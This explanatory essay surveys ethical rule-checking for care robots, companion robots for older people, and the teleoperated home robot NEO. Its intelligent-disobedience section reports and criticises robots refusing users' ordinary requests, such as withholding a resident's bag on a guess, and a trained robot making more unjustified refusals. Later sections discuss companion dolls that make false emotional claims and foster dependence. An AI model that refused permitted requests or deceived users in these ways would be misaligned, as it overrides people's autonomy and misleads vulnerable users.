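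Once a model passes, other tools can automatically translate it into code for the robot, which reduces the risk of a programmer introducing a new mistake. But ALMI is still a prototype, and the fall in its demonstration video is simulated. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* lists ALMI as "deployed", which is probably an overstatement if it means routine use in people's homes.

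### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

*Runtime enforcement* is software that watches a system while it runs and blocks or changes actions that break a rule. Jaeeun Shim and Ronald Arkin designed an early example for people with Parkinson's disease, which weakens control of the facial muscles. Patients often have trouble showing emotion, so their carers may misread them. Their paper, *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, describes a robot that steps in to protect the dignity of both people. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Could Act as Ethical Mediators Between Patients and Caregivers*, the robot uses signs such as voice volume and face tracking to judge whether one person's behaviour threatens the other's dignity, then follows a set of rules to respond.

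In *Intervening Ethical Governor*, Shim and her colleagues ran the governor on a humanoid robot in simulated situations, then showed videos to people aged 60 or older and asked whether the robot had responded appropriately. This tests whether the responses seem right to older viewers, but not whether the robot can tell an angry carer from one who is speaking loudly to a patient who is hard of hearing.

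A newer system, SLEEC@run.time, can enforce any set of SLEEC rules. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) apply it to a humanoid robot in an imagined rehabilitation centre for people with diabetes. The robot guides patients through exercises, delivers meals and receives heart-rate and glucose data from their smartwatches.

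The robot has nine rules. Three cover the start of a training session, including what to do when a patient wants the door closed for privacy but the room is too warm. Two cover the exercises themselves, two cover mealtimes, and one covers requests for a patient's data. The last covers requests for food between meals. The robot explains why the patient can't eat yet, unless her glucose is low, in which case it gives her an approved snack and informs the nurse.

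The main exercise rule has three nested exceptions. If the patient isn't exercising, the robot normally waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If she did too few repetitions, it encourages her instead. If it has already encouraged her, it asks on its screen how she would like to continue. If the exercises have also caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

Suppose a patient stops exercising early and the robot has already encouraged her once. A monitor turns the sensor readings into yes-or-no conditions: not exercising, too few repetitions, already encouraged, no physical problem. It passes them to an executable model of the rules, which returns an obligation, in this case to ask her what she wants. Another component breaks this down into tasks, which the robot's own control software carries out in place of whatever it had planned. Staff can load a new set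 of rules while the system is running.

De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academics, who found the rules generally clear and correct and suggested improvements. One contributed to a new rule for patients who complain of being tired during exercise, and another refined it. The final rule has the robot encourage such a patient unless she has said she prefers to exercise in silence. The academics disagreed about the ban on sharing data without consent. Two thought it protected autonomy, while a third saw it as a legal requirement, and the researchers agreed with the third. All four work in computer science and have published on SLEEC rules, so their approval is weak evidence of what nurses or patients would think.

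For the main test, the researchers generated 750 random combinations of conditions and worked out the correct obligation for each. The enforcer returned the correct one every time, taking 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. They also ran 50 tests on each of 110 artificial rule sets. Processing time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but this hardly matters at realistic sizes. With 40 rules of two clauses each, the model of the rules took about 15 milliseconds.

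The perfect score shows that the software applies the rules as its designers interpret them, not that the rules are good. Under their interpretation, an exception counts only if all the earlier ones also hold. If a patient completes every repetition and then stops because her knee hurts, "too few repetitions" is false, so her pain doesn't count as an exception and the robot shows her the next exercise a minute later. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid unnecessary interruptions, and they expect the robot's ordinary programming to handle severe physical problems.

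One mealtime rule is harder to defend. It has the robot alert a nurse when a patient who isn't ready to eat is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), but only if she is in REM sleep. If she is awake, the robot only reminds her to eat. Calinescu and colleagues define exceptions differently. Read literally, their definition applies the outermost exception that is true, whether or not the earlier ones hold, so under the same rule the robot would alert a nurse even when the patient is awake. The 750 tests couldn't reveal this problem, because the expected answers were based on the same interpretation as the enforcer.

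The test conditions were also simulated, with a small wheeled robot standing in for the humanoid and receiving made-up readings. The researchers ran the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, ARI, which chose the right response. But that prototype doesn't yet implement time limits, so it can't enforce the rule's one-minute rest and couldn't handle ALMI's smoke and falls rules.

### What a proof leaves open

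A proof about ALMI applies to a model in which the robot's information is correct. If the robot asks "Are you okay?" and a voice on the television answers, it may conclude that an unconscious user is responsive but hasn't agreed to an ambulance. It then follows the repaired rule and doesn't call one. After a minute the rule stops forbidding a call, but it still doesn't require one. The robot could also mistake a deaf user for an unresponsive one and call an ambulance she doesn't want.

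The rules may also leave something out. ALMI's sample rules, for example, cover a person on the floor but not one who has collapsed in a chair. Nallur calls a machine ethically complete if it can deal with every situation, including those its designers didn't anticipate, and doubts that rules fixed in advance can make a machine complete. He also notes that verification assumes the designers have foreseen the context in which the machine will operate. Calinescu and colleagues accept that it is hard to know when a set of rules is sufficient, and call for agreed criteria for when to stop adding rules.

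People also disagree about what the rules should protect. In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill* (Landuyt, 2026), interviews with 19 engineers and caregivers showed that the two groups understood the same care values differently. Landuyt was also developing software that helps a TIAGo, the same type of robot as ALMI, move around people considerately. When 20 care receivers, caregivers and managers evaluated the software, they judged the same behaviour differently depending on the care setting. A rule that everyone accepts in one care home may therefore need rewriting in another, even though the proof that the robot follows it still holds.

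A person's consent may last for days or weeks, while a robot processes sensor data in fractions of a second. Suppose a user agrees on Monday that the robot may call for help if she falls. On Thursday she falls, feels embarrassed and tells it not to. ALMI's rule checks only whether she assents now, so Monday's agreement has no effect. A rule that relied on Monday's agreement would override her refusal. Calinescu and colleagues describe this mismatch in timescales as an open engineering challenge, but deciding which of her answers should count is also an ethical question.

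### Bending the rules

Rules can be too rigid even when they are consistent. In SLEEC@run.time, a room counts as too warm at 26°C but not at 25.9°C. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A room could then be somewhat too warm, and a resident fairly distressed. This removes the sharp cutoff, but someone still has to decide how much distress justifies opening the curtains.

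A more radical answer is to let the robot break a rule when following it would do more harm than good. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) call this pro-social rule bending and test it on a simulated robot that reminds people to take medicine. One of its rules requires it to tell a care worker if a resident acknowledges a reminder and then doesn't take the medicine. The robot can also remind the resident again, or just record the missed dose.

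To decide whether to bend the rule, the robot looks up how an elder-care practitioner with more than ten years' experience judged similar cases. It also scores each action for autonomy and wellbeing. For autonomy, recording the missed dose scores 0.5, reporting it scores −0.7, and each follow-up reminder scores 0.1 lower than the one before. The robot bends the rule only if the practitioner's judgments support it and the result fits the robot's "character", its settings for how much weight it gives autonomy and wellbeing and how much risk it accepts.

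Ramanayake and Nallur compared four characters. In every run the resident kept putting the robot off and never took the medicine.

| Medicine and doses already missed | Autonomy, very cautious | Autonomy, accepts risk | Moderate on everything | Wellbeing, accepts risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, none | Keeps reminding | Records | Records | Reports after the second broken promise |
| Minor, two | Keeps reminding | Records | Keeps reminding | Reports after the first |
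| Vital, none or two | Reports after the first | Reports after the first | Reports after the first | Reports after the first |

The last row is reassuring, since even the robots that most favoured autonomy reported a missed dose of a drug such as insulin. The first column is not reassuring, since a robot that prioritises autonomy but avoids risk ends up pestering someone about a painkiller because neither recording nor reporting fits its priorities.

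Two ethicists rated the robots' behaviour from 1 to 5, and 47 of their 48 ratings were 3 or higher. The exception was a 2 for the moderate robot's repeated reminders. However, Ramanayake and Nallur had asked the ethicists to consider each robot's character, its rules and the practitioner's verdicts, so the ratings partly measure whether each robot behaved consistently with its settings. This may be why robots that did opposite things in the same case got similar ratings.

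Rule bending is useful when a rule is too crude, such as one that treats painkillers and insulin alike. The rule could also have included an exception for minor medicines, which software could have checked. With bending, what the robot does depends on the stored verdicts, and one new verdict can change it. Ramanayake and Nallur accept that their robot is less predictable than one that only follows rules, and say that the simulated version isn't intended for real use. A written exception seems better for an emergency call. Bending makes more sense when there are too many variations to list and a mistake does little damage.

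### Refusing an order

Ramanayake and Nallur's robot also has a rule against disobeying the user. Research on *intelligent disobedience* is about when a robot should disobey. The term comes from guide dogs, which learn to ignore a command that would lead their handler into danger.

*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) sets out five steps for a robot. The robot needs to know its permanent objectives, such as keeping people safe, and work out what the person wants now and how they plan to get it. It then checks whether the plan conflicts with the permanent objectives and, if so, looks for a way to resolve the conflict.

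In one example, a care-home resident called Mohammed has breathing problems and depression, and he misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks the robot to help him relax and to bring his bag from another room. The robot offers him chewing gum instead. When he insists on the bag, the robot concludes that he wants a cigarette, refuses, and suggests meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse.

This is a bad refusal, because the robot kept a man from his own belongings on a guess about what was in them. Paster and colleagues admit that the bag might contain a phone he wants to use, and that he might choose to smoke if the decision were his. The robot could have asked him, or brought the bag and reminded him that the home doesn't allow smoking. A guide dog's refusal is much easier to justify, because the dog can see the traffic and its handler doesn't want to be hit by a car.

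*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models cases like the guide dog's as a mathematical game in which a person gives instructions and a better-informed assistant decides whether to follow them. Under the best strategies, the two reach the goal if there is a safe route, and the assistant still prevents harm if there isn't. It is unclear whether the robot is better informed than Mohammed and whether the two want the same thing.

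Paster and colleagues proposed tests but did not report running any. *When Robots Say No* (2025) tested disobedience in simulation. A robot that always obeyed had an unsafe-action rate of 70.2%. A simple policy of refusing risky commands cut this to 25.8%, and a policy learned by trial and error cut it to 0.5%. But the trained robot refused 19.2 commands per run, compared with 10.6 under the simple policy, and a smaller share of its refusals were justified (78% against 91%). That is roughly four unjustified refusals per run instead of one. In the same project, 54 people rated a robot's responses to unsafe commands, but their average age was 22, and people who depend on a robot for meals may feel differently about being refused.

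A robot can also disobey partially. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) gives the example of a wheelchair that blends its user's instructions with its own goals. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) recommends another safeguard, which is to let the user overrule a refusal. One of its examples is a home robot that won't fetch a beer because its owner is an alcoholic. If he can overrule the robot, the refusal works as a reminder, and he still decides what he drinks in his own home. Letting the user overrule a refusal would be dangerous if a care-home resident in a mental-health crisis asked for a knife, so a nurse would probably need the final say over some requests.

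## Companion robots for older people

ALMI and the Andersons' Nao are prototypes, but thousands of older people already live with companion robots, which are implicit ethical agents at most. Some talk and give reminders, while others just move and make noises when someone strokes them.

### What the robots do

Three well-known designs are Paro, a robotic baby seal for people with dementia; ElliQ, a talking tabletop device; and Hyodol, a Korean doll that acts like a grandchild. Chinese care homes use a wider variety of robots.

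| | Senses | Decides alone | Alerts a person | In use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paro | Touch and voices | How to move and what sounds to make | Never | Unknown |
| ElliQ | Speech | What to say | Offers safety monitoring | Total unknown; over 800 in one New York programme |
| Hyodol | Touch, speech and movement | What to say and how to label the user's answers | Shares health data with relatives and welfare workers | About 14,500 in South Korea |
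| Chinese care-home robots | Speech and, in some, camera images | Conversation, games and patrols | Some raise an alarm after a fall or a call for help | Unknown |

Paro is a robotic seal that weighs about as much as a newborn baby. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes its five sensors and the software that responds to them by moving the tail, flippers and eyelids and making a baby seal's cries. Paro can't call a nurse, so a carer has to notice if the person holding it is upset.

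Hyodol is a soft doll about 50 cm tall with touch sensors, microphones and motion sensors. Twice a day it asks about mood, pain, sleep, meals and medicine. Software turns the answers into text, and a language model labels them positive, neutral or negative. Users can also chat with it freely. According to The Straits Times' *AI dolls bring comfort to lonely seniors in ageing South Korea*, the doll uses ChatGPT along with scripts that the company's head, Kim Ji-hee, based on interviews with older people. The company's figure of 14,500 dolls doesn't show how many people still use theirs.

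The sources are less clear about when Hyodol alerts someone. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) write in *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* that relatives and welfare centres can see the monitoring data in an app. Reporter.gr's *Κούκλες AI κάνουν συντροφιά σε ηλικιωμένους στη Νότια Κορέα* mentions that they are also notified when needed. But in *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) list continuous emergency monitoring and alerts as future work.

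Some of Hyodol's records may also be a poor measure of what users do. *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot* explains that the doll asks users to hold its hand after taking their medicine. If the software counts that touch as a dose, it will also count one when someone holds the doll's hand but forgets the tablet.

Global Times visited the Shenzhen Nursing Home in China in August 2026. One robot there recites poetry, another leads tai chi, and a small one called Wukong listens to residents' stories, sums up their feelings and offers a few words of comfort. Other robots are built mainly for safety. The care-home version of Datou Aliang, made in Nanjing, patrols at set times and raises an alarm when someone calls for help. When a reporter for 扬子晚报's *养老我来验* (2026) lay down on the floor at the maker's premises, the robot announced four seconds later that it had alerted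 the family. The fall was staged in front of the robot, and a real fall behind a bathroom door would be harder to detect.

### Controlled trials of Paro

Moyle and colleagues ran the largest trial of Paro up to 2017, with 415 residents with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. It was cluster-randomised, meaning the researchers randomly assigned whole homes to a treatment. If they had assigned individual residents, people in the comparison groups might have come across the robot in the lounge. Nine homes received Paro, ten received the same seal with its robotic features disabled, and nine continued with usual care.

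A research assistant gave each resident Paro, the robot seal, three afternoons a week for ten weeks. Each time, the assistant gave a short scripted introduction, then left for 15 minutes. In earlier studies a person had encouraged residents to interact with Paro, so it was hard to tell whether the robot or the person had helped. Researchers coded videos for engagement, mood and agitation, and care staff also rated agitation on a questionnaire. The table shows the significant differences after ten weeks, measured in standard deviations. Moyle and colleagues treat 0.2 as small and 0.6 as medium.

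| Outcome | Paro against switched-off seal | Paro against usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 more | Not compared |
| Positive talk | 0.29 more | Not compared |
| Pleasure | No significant difference | 0.20 more |
| Agitation on video | No significant difference | 0.12 less |
| Agitation rated by staff | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Paro held residents' attention better than the switched-off seal, but it didn't clearly improve their mood or reduce their agitation more. It gave them more pleasure in the first week, but this advantage was no longer significant by week 5, so some of the effect was probably novelty. The small benefits over usual care are also uncertain, because the researchers made dozens of comparisons and a few would look significant by chance.

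Residents with Paro showed more anger than those in usual care in weeks 1 and 5. The videos suggested that this came from a small group of residents, whose anger wasn't directed at the seal. In some cases the session had interrupted them, other residents kept handling the seal, or the assistant had taken it away. Moyle and colleagues still count anger as a possible adverse effect. They also suggest that homes with little money could use a soft toy instead, and that Paro shouldn't replace staff time.

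The residents who most need calming may benefit least from Paro. In a study covered by *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing*, people with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a benefit. A 2018 paper from Moyle's group used armbands to measure activity, and *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* reports greater reductions in steps by day and night. That could mean residents were less restless or that they were getting less exercise.

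*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (2026) compared one Paro session a week with three among 85 participants in six homes. After a month, carers in the three-session group reported a significantly lower burden. The difference in residents' symptoms was not significant (p = 0.068), and the trial was too small to show whether there was a real benefit. It had no group without Paro, so it tested only whether three weekly sessions work better than one.

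### Evidence for the talking robots

There is less controlled evidence for talking robots. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom received an AI care robot. Changes in loneliness, social isolation and depression differed significantly between the two groups. The same review covers a study of Hyodol users in which some groups became less lonely and depressed, but the changes were not statistically significant.

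The larger Hyodol study had no control group. Jung, Kim and colleagues surveyed 278 users in rural areas before and after about six months with the doll. The average score on a 15-point depression questionnaire fell from 6.69 to 5.05, and the number at high risk of depression fell from 92 to 51. But the users were also receiving home-care visits and remote mental-health interviews, and the first survey ran from December to March and the second from July to November, so some people may have felt better because winter was over. The 14 users whom clinicians had diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms did not improve significantly, although this group is too small to rule out a benefit.

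People who started more chats with Hyodol improved more. This may be because chatting helps, or because people chat more when they feel better.

No controlled trial of ElliQ seems to be available. According to Reporter.gr, 94% of users in the New York programme said they felt less lonely. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have felt less lonely anyway, and people who disliked the device may have stopped using it before anyone asked them.

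Makers' claims need even more caution. The Chinese company UBTECH told Global Times that its companionship model recognises more than 20 emotions with over 90% accuracy, but the Global Times article doesn't describe a test with care-home residents. *从能用到好用，养老机器人还要迈几道坎* (母, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily, describes companion robots that recognised 95% of speech in the laboratory but less than 60% in care homes, because of dialects, unclear speech and background noise.

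### When a user forgets that she agreed

Suppose a woman with early dementia agrees in March to let her doll share her answers about sleep, mood and meals with a welfare worker. By June she has forgotten this, and she tells the doll that she has stopped eating dinner to save money. She is upset when the worker mentions it.

To avoid this, the doll would have to detect whether she still understands who will receive her answers. Asking "Is that all right?" isn't enough, because she may say yes without following the question. If the doll fails to detect that she no longer understands, it passes on something she thought was private. The opposite error makes it stop sharing her answers, so nobody finds out that she isn't eating. Asking her every day would help protect her privacy, but frequent reminders that other people receive her answers could frighten her.

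Hyodol relies on consent given in advance. Kim told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that users agree to share certain health-related recordings with welfare workers, and that the company uses voice recordings only internally, to train the chatbot. According to Reporter.gr, the company anonymises users' data and deletes it after three years. These measures limit what happens to the recordings, but they don't show whether the user still agrees to be recorded.

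Moyle and colleagues obtained written consent from each resident, or from next of kin if the resident wasn't capable of giving it, and asked for the resident's verbal assent at every session. Getting assent is easier for Paro than for recording because a resident can see the seal and push it away, but she can't see a recording. (ALMI's falls rule also depends on assent in the moment, but only for an emergency call.) Before each check-in, Hyodol could say who will receive the answers and skip the questions if the user objects. Getting assent for free conversation is harder because a private subject can come up at any time, and visitors may not know that the doll is listening.

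### When a user believes the robot is alive

Many Hyodol users cover the doll with a blanket at night or knit clothes for it. Some are probably playing, as adults do with a grandchild's teddy bear, but others may believe that a child is living with them.

The doll would have to distinguish pretence from belief, and its design makes this difficult. It asks users to share their snacks, although it can't eat. A man who offers it a biscuit may believe it's hungry, or he may just be doing what it asked.

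If the doll fails to detect that he really believes it is a child, he might turn down an outing because he doesn't want to leave it alone. A breakdown could also be very distressing, because a frozen robot might look to him like a sick or dead child. Li Chunhong, who runs a social-work organisation in Beijing, told Guangming Daily about voice robots that became slow and froze, and said that upkeep could cost more than the robots themselves.

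The opposite mistake is to patronise a man who knows he has a doll by repeatedly correcting him. Even a justified correction does harm if it distresses someone who then forgets it and has to hear it again the next day.

Makers of companion robots don't seem to have a good answer yet for users who forget that they are dealing with a machine. The EU requirement to tell people they are dealing with AI helps only while they remember it. Zhao Siquan, an analyst at the research firm IDC China, told Global Times that designers should clearly distinguish robots from humans and present them as companions, not as substitutes for human relationships. Hyodol's grandchild persona does the reverse by encouraging users to treat the doll as family. A carer who knows the user can probably judge whether he needs correcting better than any software in the doll could.

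### When a remark may be a warning

An older woman tells her companion robot, "I won't be a nuisance for much longer." She might be thinking about suicide, or she might be moving in with her sister. Another user says her son shouts at her when she asks for her bank card. This could be a sign of abuse, or he may have lost his temper once.

To recognise a warning, the robot would have to hear the words correctly and then interpret them using what it knows about her life. Better speech recognition would help it hear the words. As 母 reports, a team in Guangzhou raised recognition from about 60% to 90% in three months by training its device on common commands in Cantonese and Hakka. That training may not help with a hint about suicide, which isn't a common command. Labelling answers positive, neutral or negative wouldn't be enough either, because a warning such as "I've sorted everything out and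 I feel calm now" sounds positive.

If the robot misses a warning, the user could die or abuse could continue. A false alarm could bring a stranger to her door and lead her to stop confiding in the robot. Real warnings are rare, so false alarms would probably outnumber them. In an invented example, 14,500 users each say 50 sentences a day to their dolls. If the software wrongly flags one harmless sentence in 10,000, it produces about 72 false alarms a day. If it also catches five real warnings a day, about one alarm in 15 is real.

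The depression study by Jung, Lee and colleagues shows how far the technology has to go. They trained a model on the 2024 records of 170 Hyodol users, including how often they chatted, patted the doll, ate meals and played quizzes. They then tested it on 45 people from 2025, ten of whom a psychiatrist had diagnosed with depression needing referral. The model caught nine of the ten but also flagged 28 of the other 35. Only 24% of the people it flagged had such depression, hardly better than the 22% that would result from flagging everyone. (A second set of results in the paper implies 40 flagged people instead of 37, although the model appears to be the same.)

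Too many false alarms can lead people to ignore the real ones. One Chinese care home installed a fall-detecting radar that sent staff running to residents' rooms more than ten times a night. They often found the residents asleep, and someone eventually unplugged the radar.

Better alarms can save lives if someone who can help is nearby. At a care centre in Beijing, a bedside monitor detected one night that a resident's heart rate had suddenly slowed. The duty doctor examined him and the centre sent him to hospital, where he received a pacemaker. In Chongqing, a companion robot called Peipei alerted its owner's emergency contact, a son in another city, after the owner slipped in the bathroom. A social worker from a nearby community office went instead and arrived ten minutes after getting the message.

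A relative may be the wrong person to alert about abuse. Hyodol's data goes to guardians as well as welfare centres, so if a son who abuses his mother is also her guardian, a warning could reach him and put her in more danger. A system for detecting abuse would need a contact outside the family. There seems to be no public test of how reliably Hyodol or ElliQ recognises remarks about abuse or suicide.

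### When a user withdraws from people

Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old Hyodol user who lives alone, told AFP that she never gets hurt when she is with the doll. She has been through a difficult divorce and severe depression, and has limited contact with her daughter. For someone like her, the doll may well be better than an empty flat, but another user may start to prefer it to people she could still see. According to Сега's *В Южна Корея хората над 65 години се справят с депресията*, some users spend nearly all their time with the robot and exclude social contact.

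A robot would need to know about visits, phone calls and outings to detect whether a user is withdrawing from other people, but it mainly records how people use it. Frequent conversation with the robot could be a sign of withdrawal, yet in the six-month Hyodol study it was associated with a larger improvement in depression. If the robot misses a withdrawal, the user may lose friends who are hard to replace. If it raises a false alarm, it nags a contented person about her social life, or someone takes away a robot whose company she enjoys.

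Kim says Hyodol isn't a substitute for human care, but the doll's scripts encourage attachment. Reporter.gr quotes one doll telling its owner to remember to play with it three times a day. Designers could easily write a script that suggests ringing a friend instead. They could also ask users and welfare workers about changes in social contact, and not treat heavy use as a success in itself.

Oh Sun-hwa, the nurse who recommended the doll to Bang, has seen it ease depression but worries that families will visit less if they think a machine is caring for their parents. In a survey of 104 older Koreans reported in The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026), 29.8% had a similar worry about care robots. Even if a doll detected that visits had fallen, it couldn't determine whether it was the cause.

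### Deception and real comfort

The most common moral objection to these robots is that they deceive vulnerable people. Paro behaves like an animal that responds to affection, and Hyodol says "I love you" but feels no love. On this view, a user who feels loved has been misled about something important, even if she is happy. The objection is especially serious for users with dementia, who are the most easily deceived and the least able to correct the mistake.

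Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues reviewed 248 publications for *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025) and found no agreement on when it is wrong for social robots to deceive older people. Some writers treat deception as wrong by definition. Others focus on robots that look like people or animals and on users who can't tell them from living beings. There are signs that some benefits, such as less stress or more communication with relatives, may be easier to achieve if carers accept some deception. The literature doesn't settle whether such benefits would justify the deception.

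Some writers think a companion robot satisfies older people's emotional needs only superficially, while others point out that during a pandemic many older people would otherwise have no company at all. Part of the disagreement is about what good care means. A robot can provide some of it if good care means getting certain results, such as a calmer resident, but no current robot can if it has to include a relationship with someone who cares.

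The review describes these positions without assessing them, and warns that much of the debate lacks empirical support. Its literature search took place in early 2023, so most of the work it covers was probably not written with open-ended conversational dolls in mind.

One reply to the charge is that comfort doesn't have to depend on a false belief. People cry at films without thinking the characters are real, and an adult can find a soft toy soothing. A care worker in Shanghai made a similar point to Guangming Daily, saying that a resident's smile was real even though the robotic cat was fake. She added that he soon put the cat down when no carer was with him.

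The trial by Moyle and colleagues gives this reply some support. Compared with usual care, the working seal and the switched-off one reduced the time residents showed no emotion by about the same amount. So at least some of the benefit came without simulated signs of life. But the researchers didn't measure what residents believed, and someone with severe dementia might think a motionless toy is a sleeping animal.

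The reply works better for Paro than for Hyodol. Paro's seal cry isn't a statement, and a person can enjoy it without believing anything false. But Hyodol greets a returning user with "I waited for you all day" and asks her to take it along next time. Even if she knows it's a doll, she may feel guilty about going out. Kim wrote the character to depend on its user because many older Koreans worked hard for their families and feel empty when nobody needs them. That reason is considerate, but the users' wish to be needed is also why the false statement affects them so strongly.

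It is easier to separate comfort from false claims in a doll's script than in a seal's behaviour. The doll could say "Welcome home, shall we have some music?" without claiming to have missed anyone. Researchers could give this version to half of a group of new users and the current version to the other half, then compare how lonely the two halves feel and how often they go out.

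## Household robots controlled by language models

Unlike a companion doll, the humanoid home robot NEO is meant to do physical chores, such as rearranging a living room. Its maker, 1X, began in Norway and now has its headquarters in California. NEO is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and takes spoken orders in ordinary language. A language model interprets the owner's requests, and other software moves the body. From what 1X has described, NEO has built-in limits but no explicit duties to weigh against each other, so it is closer to an implicit ethical agent than an explicit one.

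### What 1X has delivered

1X opened orders in October 2025 at $20,000 per robot, or $499 a month. According to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), customers booked the next year's entire production of 10,000 robots within five days. A booking required only a refundable $200 deposit, as SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* notes, so the bookings are weaker evidence of demand than completed sales would be.

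1X's factory in Hayward, California, was in full production by the end of April 2026, but the company was giving priority to its own employees, who test the robots at home. It promised to ship the first robots to customers before the end of the year. Dagens PS's *Robotmiljonären köper lyxstuga för 89 miljoner*, published late in 2026, still contained no confirmation that deliveries had begun. Most of what outsiders know about NEO therefore comes from the company and from demonstrations to journalists.

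It is also unclear how much NEO can do without help. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) promised that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. But OODA Loop's *1X NEO*, a brief online in August 2026, notes that 1X had not specified which functions would work at launch without a person.

In one early press test, NEO took more than a minute to get a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person controlled it remotely the whole time, so the robot was clumsy even with a human making its decisions.

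In January 2026, 1X introduced a model that it says lets its NEO robot attempt tasks nobody has shown it. The company claimed in a press release that the robot could now act "across countless scenarios". In videos, NEO irons a shirt, opens sliding doors and scrubs a plate. But according to SMARTmania, the model needs 12 seconds of computing to plan five seconds of movement.

Other companies are trying to sell household help from robots. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes Tau Robotics, which brings a humanoid to customers' homes in San Francisco and charges $60 an hour for cleaning. Such services are still unusual. According to the research firm Counterpoint, over 60% of the robots shipped between January and June 2026 went to entertainers, researchers or companies gathering training data.

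### When a person takes over

When NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, its owner can book a session with a 1X employee in the United States. The owner gives the employee access to the robot with a voice command or a phone. The employee puts on a virtual-reality headset, looks around the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, and guides the robot through the task. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, the employee can also hear through the robot. During the session, rings of light change colour where the robot's ears would be.

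1X is more open about this than some of its competitors. When Tesla showed its Optimus robots at a party in 2024, people were partly controlling them remotely, and Elon Musk didn't mention it on stage.

Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025) reports that 1X can also protect privacy by blurring people in the picture and letting owners mark rooms where the operator can't send the robot. But blurring people doesn't hide letters on the kitchen table, and SMARTmania notes that a robot barred from the bathroom can't clean it on its own either.

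All of these controls belong to the owner, who may not be the person living with the robot. 1X's *NEO* also advertises that owners can pilot the robot themselves from anywhere in the world. A son who buys one for his mother could approve an operator's session, or steer the robot into her kitchen himself, without asking her. She would know from the coloured lights that somebody was watching only if she remembered what they meant. A better design would have the robot ask whoever is in the room for permission, and end the session if that person objected.

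1X expects to need fewer remote sessions as NEO learns. But its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, says in an interview covered by Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X* that remote operation will never disappear, because it is useful in itself. He uses a NEO to attend meetings at his company while he travels. Homes with such robots will probably always have a way for someone to look in remotely, so there need to be good rules about who may use it.

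### From a spoken request to a movement

1X's *Redwood AI* (2025) explains how NEO turns speech into action. If its owner says, "My hands are full, could you get the door?", the steps are roughly these:

1. A language model running outside the robot picks out the goal from the conversation, which is to open the door.
2. Another program converts the goal into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
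3. Redwood, a smaller model on board the robot, combines the vector with camera images and with readings of the joints' positions and forces. About five times a second, it produces commands for the arms, hands, legs and pelvis.
4. A controller works out how to carry out these commands without the robot falling over.
5. Limits on force and speed restrict what the motors can do.

The controller in step 4 learned to balance in simulation. 1X's *redwood mobility* explains that the engineers randomly varied friction, weight and sensor errors during training so that the controller would cope with real floors. It takes commands from Redwood or a remote operator, and both depend on it to keep the robot upright.

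The arrangement has changed since 1X described it in June 2025. The company's later product page mentions a built-in language model, so customers' robots may do more of the work on board. The model from January 2026 also replaces part of step 3. According to 1X, it generates a video of the robot doing the task from a written prompt and a picture of the scene. A separate model then works out the movements that would lead from each frame to the next.

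eWeek's *How 1X Is Teaching Its Humanoid Robot to Learn on Its Own* reports that some of the generated videos look correct but get physics or depth subtly wrong, so the real hand misses the object. Generating several videos and choosing the best one helps. But the checks 1X describes concern whether a movement will work, so a video in which NEO puts away the wrong object could pass them.

### Which errors the limits can catch

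The lowest safety layers protect people from the robot's body. Artificial Corner's *From AI Slop to Robotics Slop* lists soft materials, rounded edges, capped motor force, collision sensors, and lower speeds in tight spaces. Software is also meant to stop 1X's NEO from picking up anything heavy, hot or sharp. Cooking will not be available to the first users because, according to 1X's *Neo Cooking with Nick*, the company wants the robot to gain experience with safer tasks first.

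| Error | What could catch it |
|---|---|
| The language model misunderstands the request | The owner, if NEO states the goal before it starts |
| A glass begins to slip | Touch sensors in the fingers |
| A foot lands badly on the stairs | The balance controller |
| NEO bumps into someone | Collision sensors and the cap on force |
| NEO reaches for a knife | The block on sharp objects, if the software recognises the knife |
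| NEO puts away a walking frame that someone needs | None of the physical limits |

At its listed walking speed of 1.4 metres a second, NEO travels 28 cm between one set of Redwood's commands and the next. A toddler can get in the way within that distance, so NEO also needs a control layer that reacts faster than Redwood to avoid hurting the child.

Force limits can't be very low, because chores take strength. 1X says NEO can lift 70 kg, and Al Bayan's *بأوتار صناعية.. «1X» تطور يداً روبوتية تنافس حركة الإنسان* reports a fingertip force of up to 45 newtons, about the weight of a 4.6 kg object. The block on heavy objects therefore depends on software that stops the robot from lifting things it is strong enough to lift. Blocking hot objects is even harder, because a hot pan often looks the same as a cold one.

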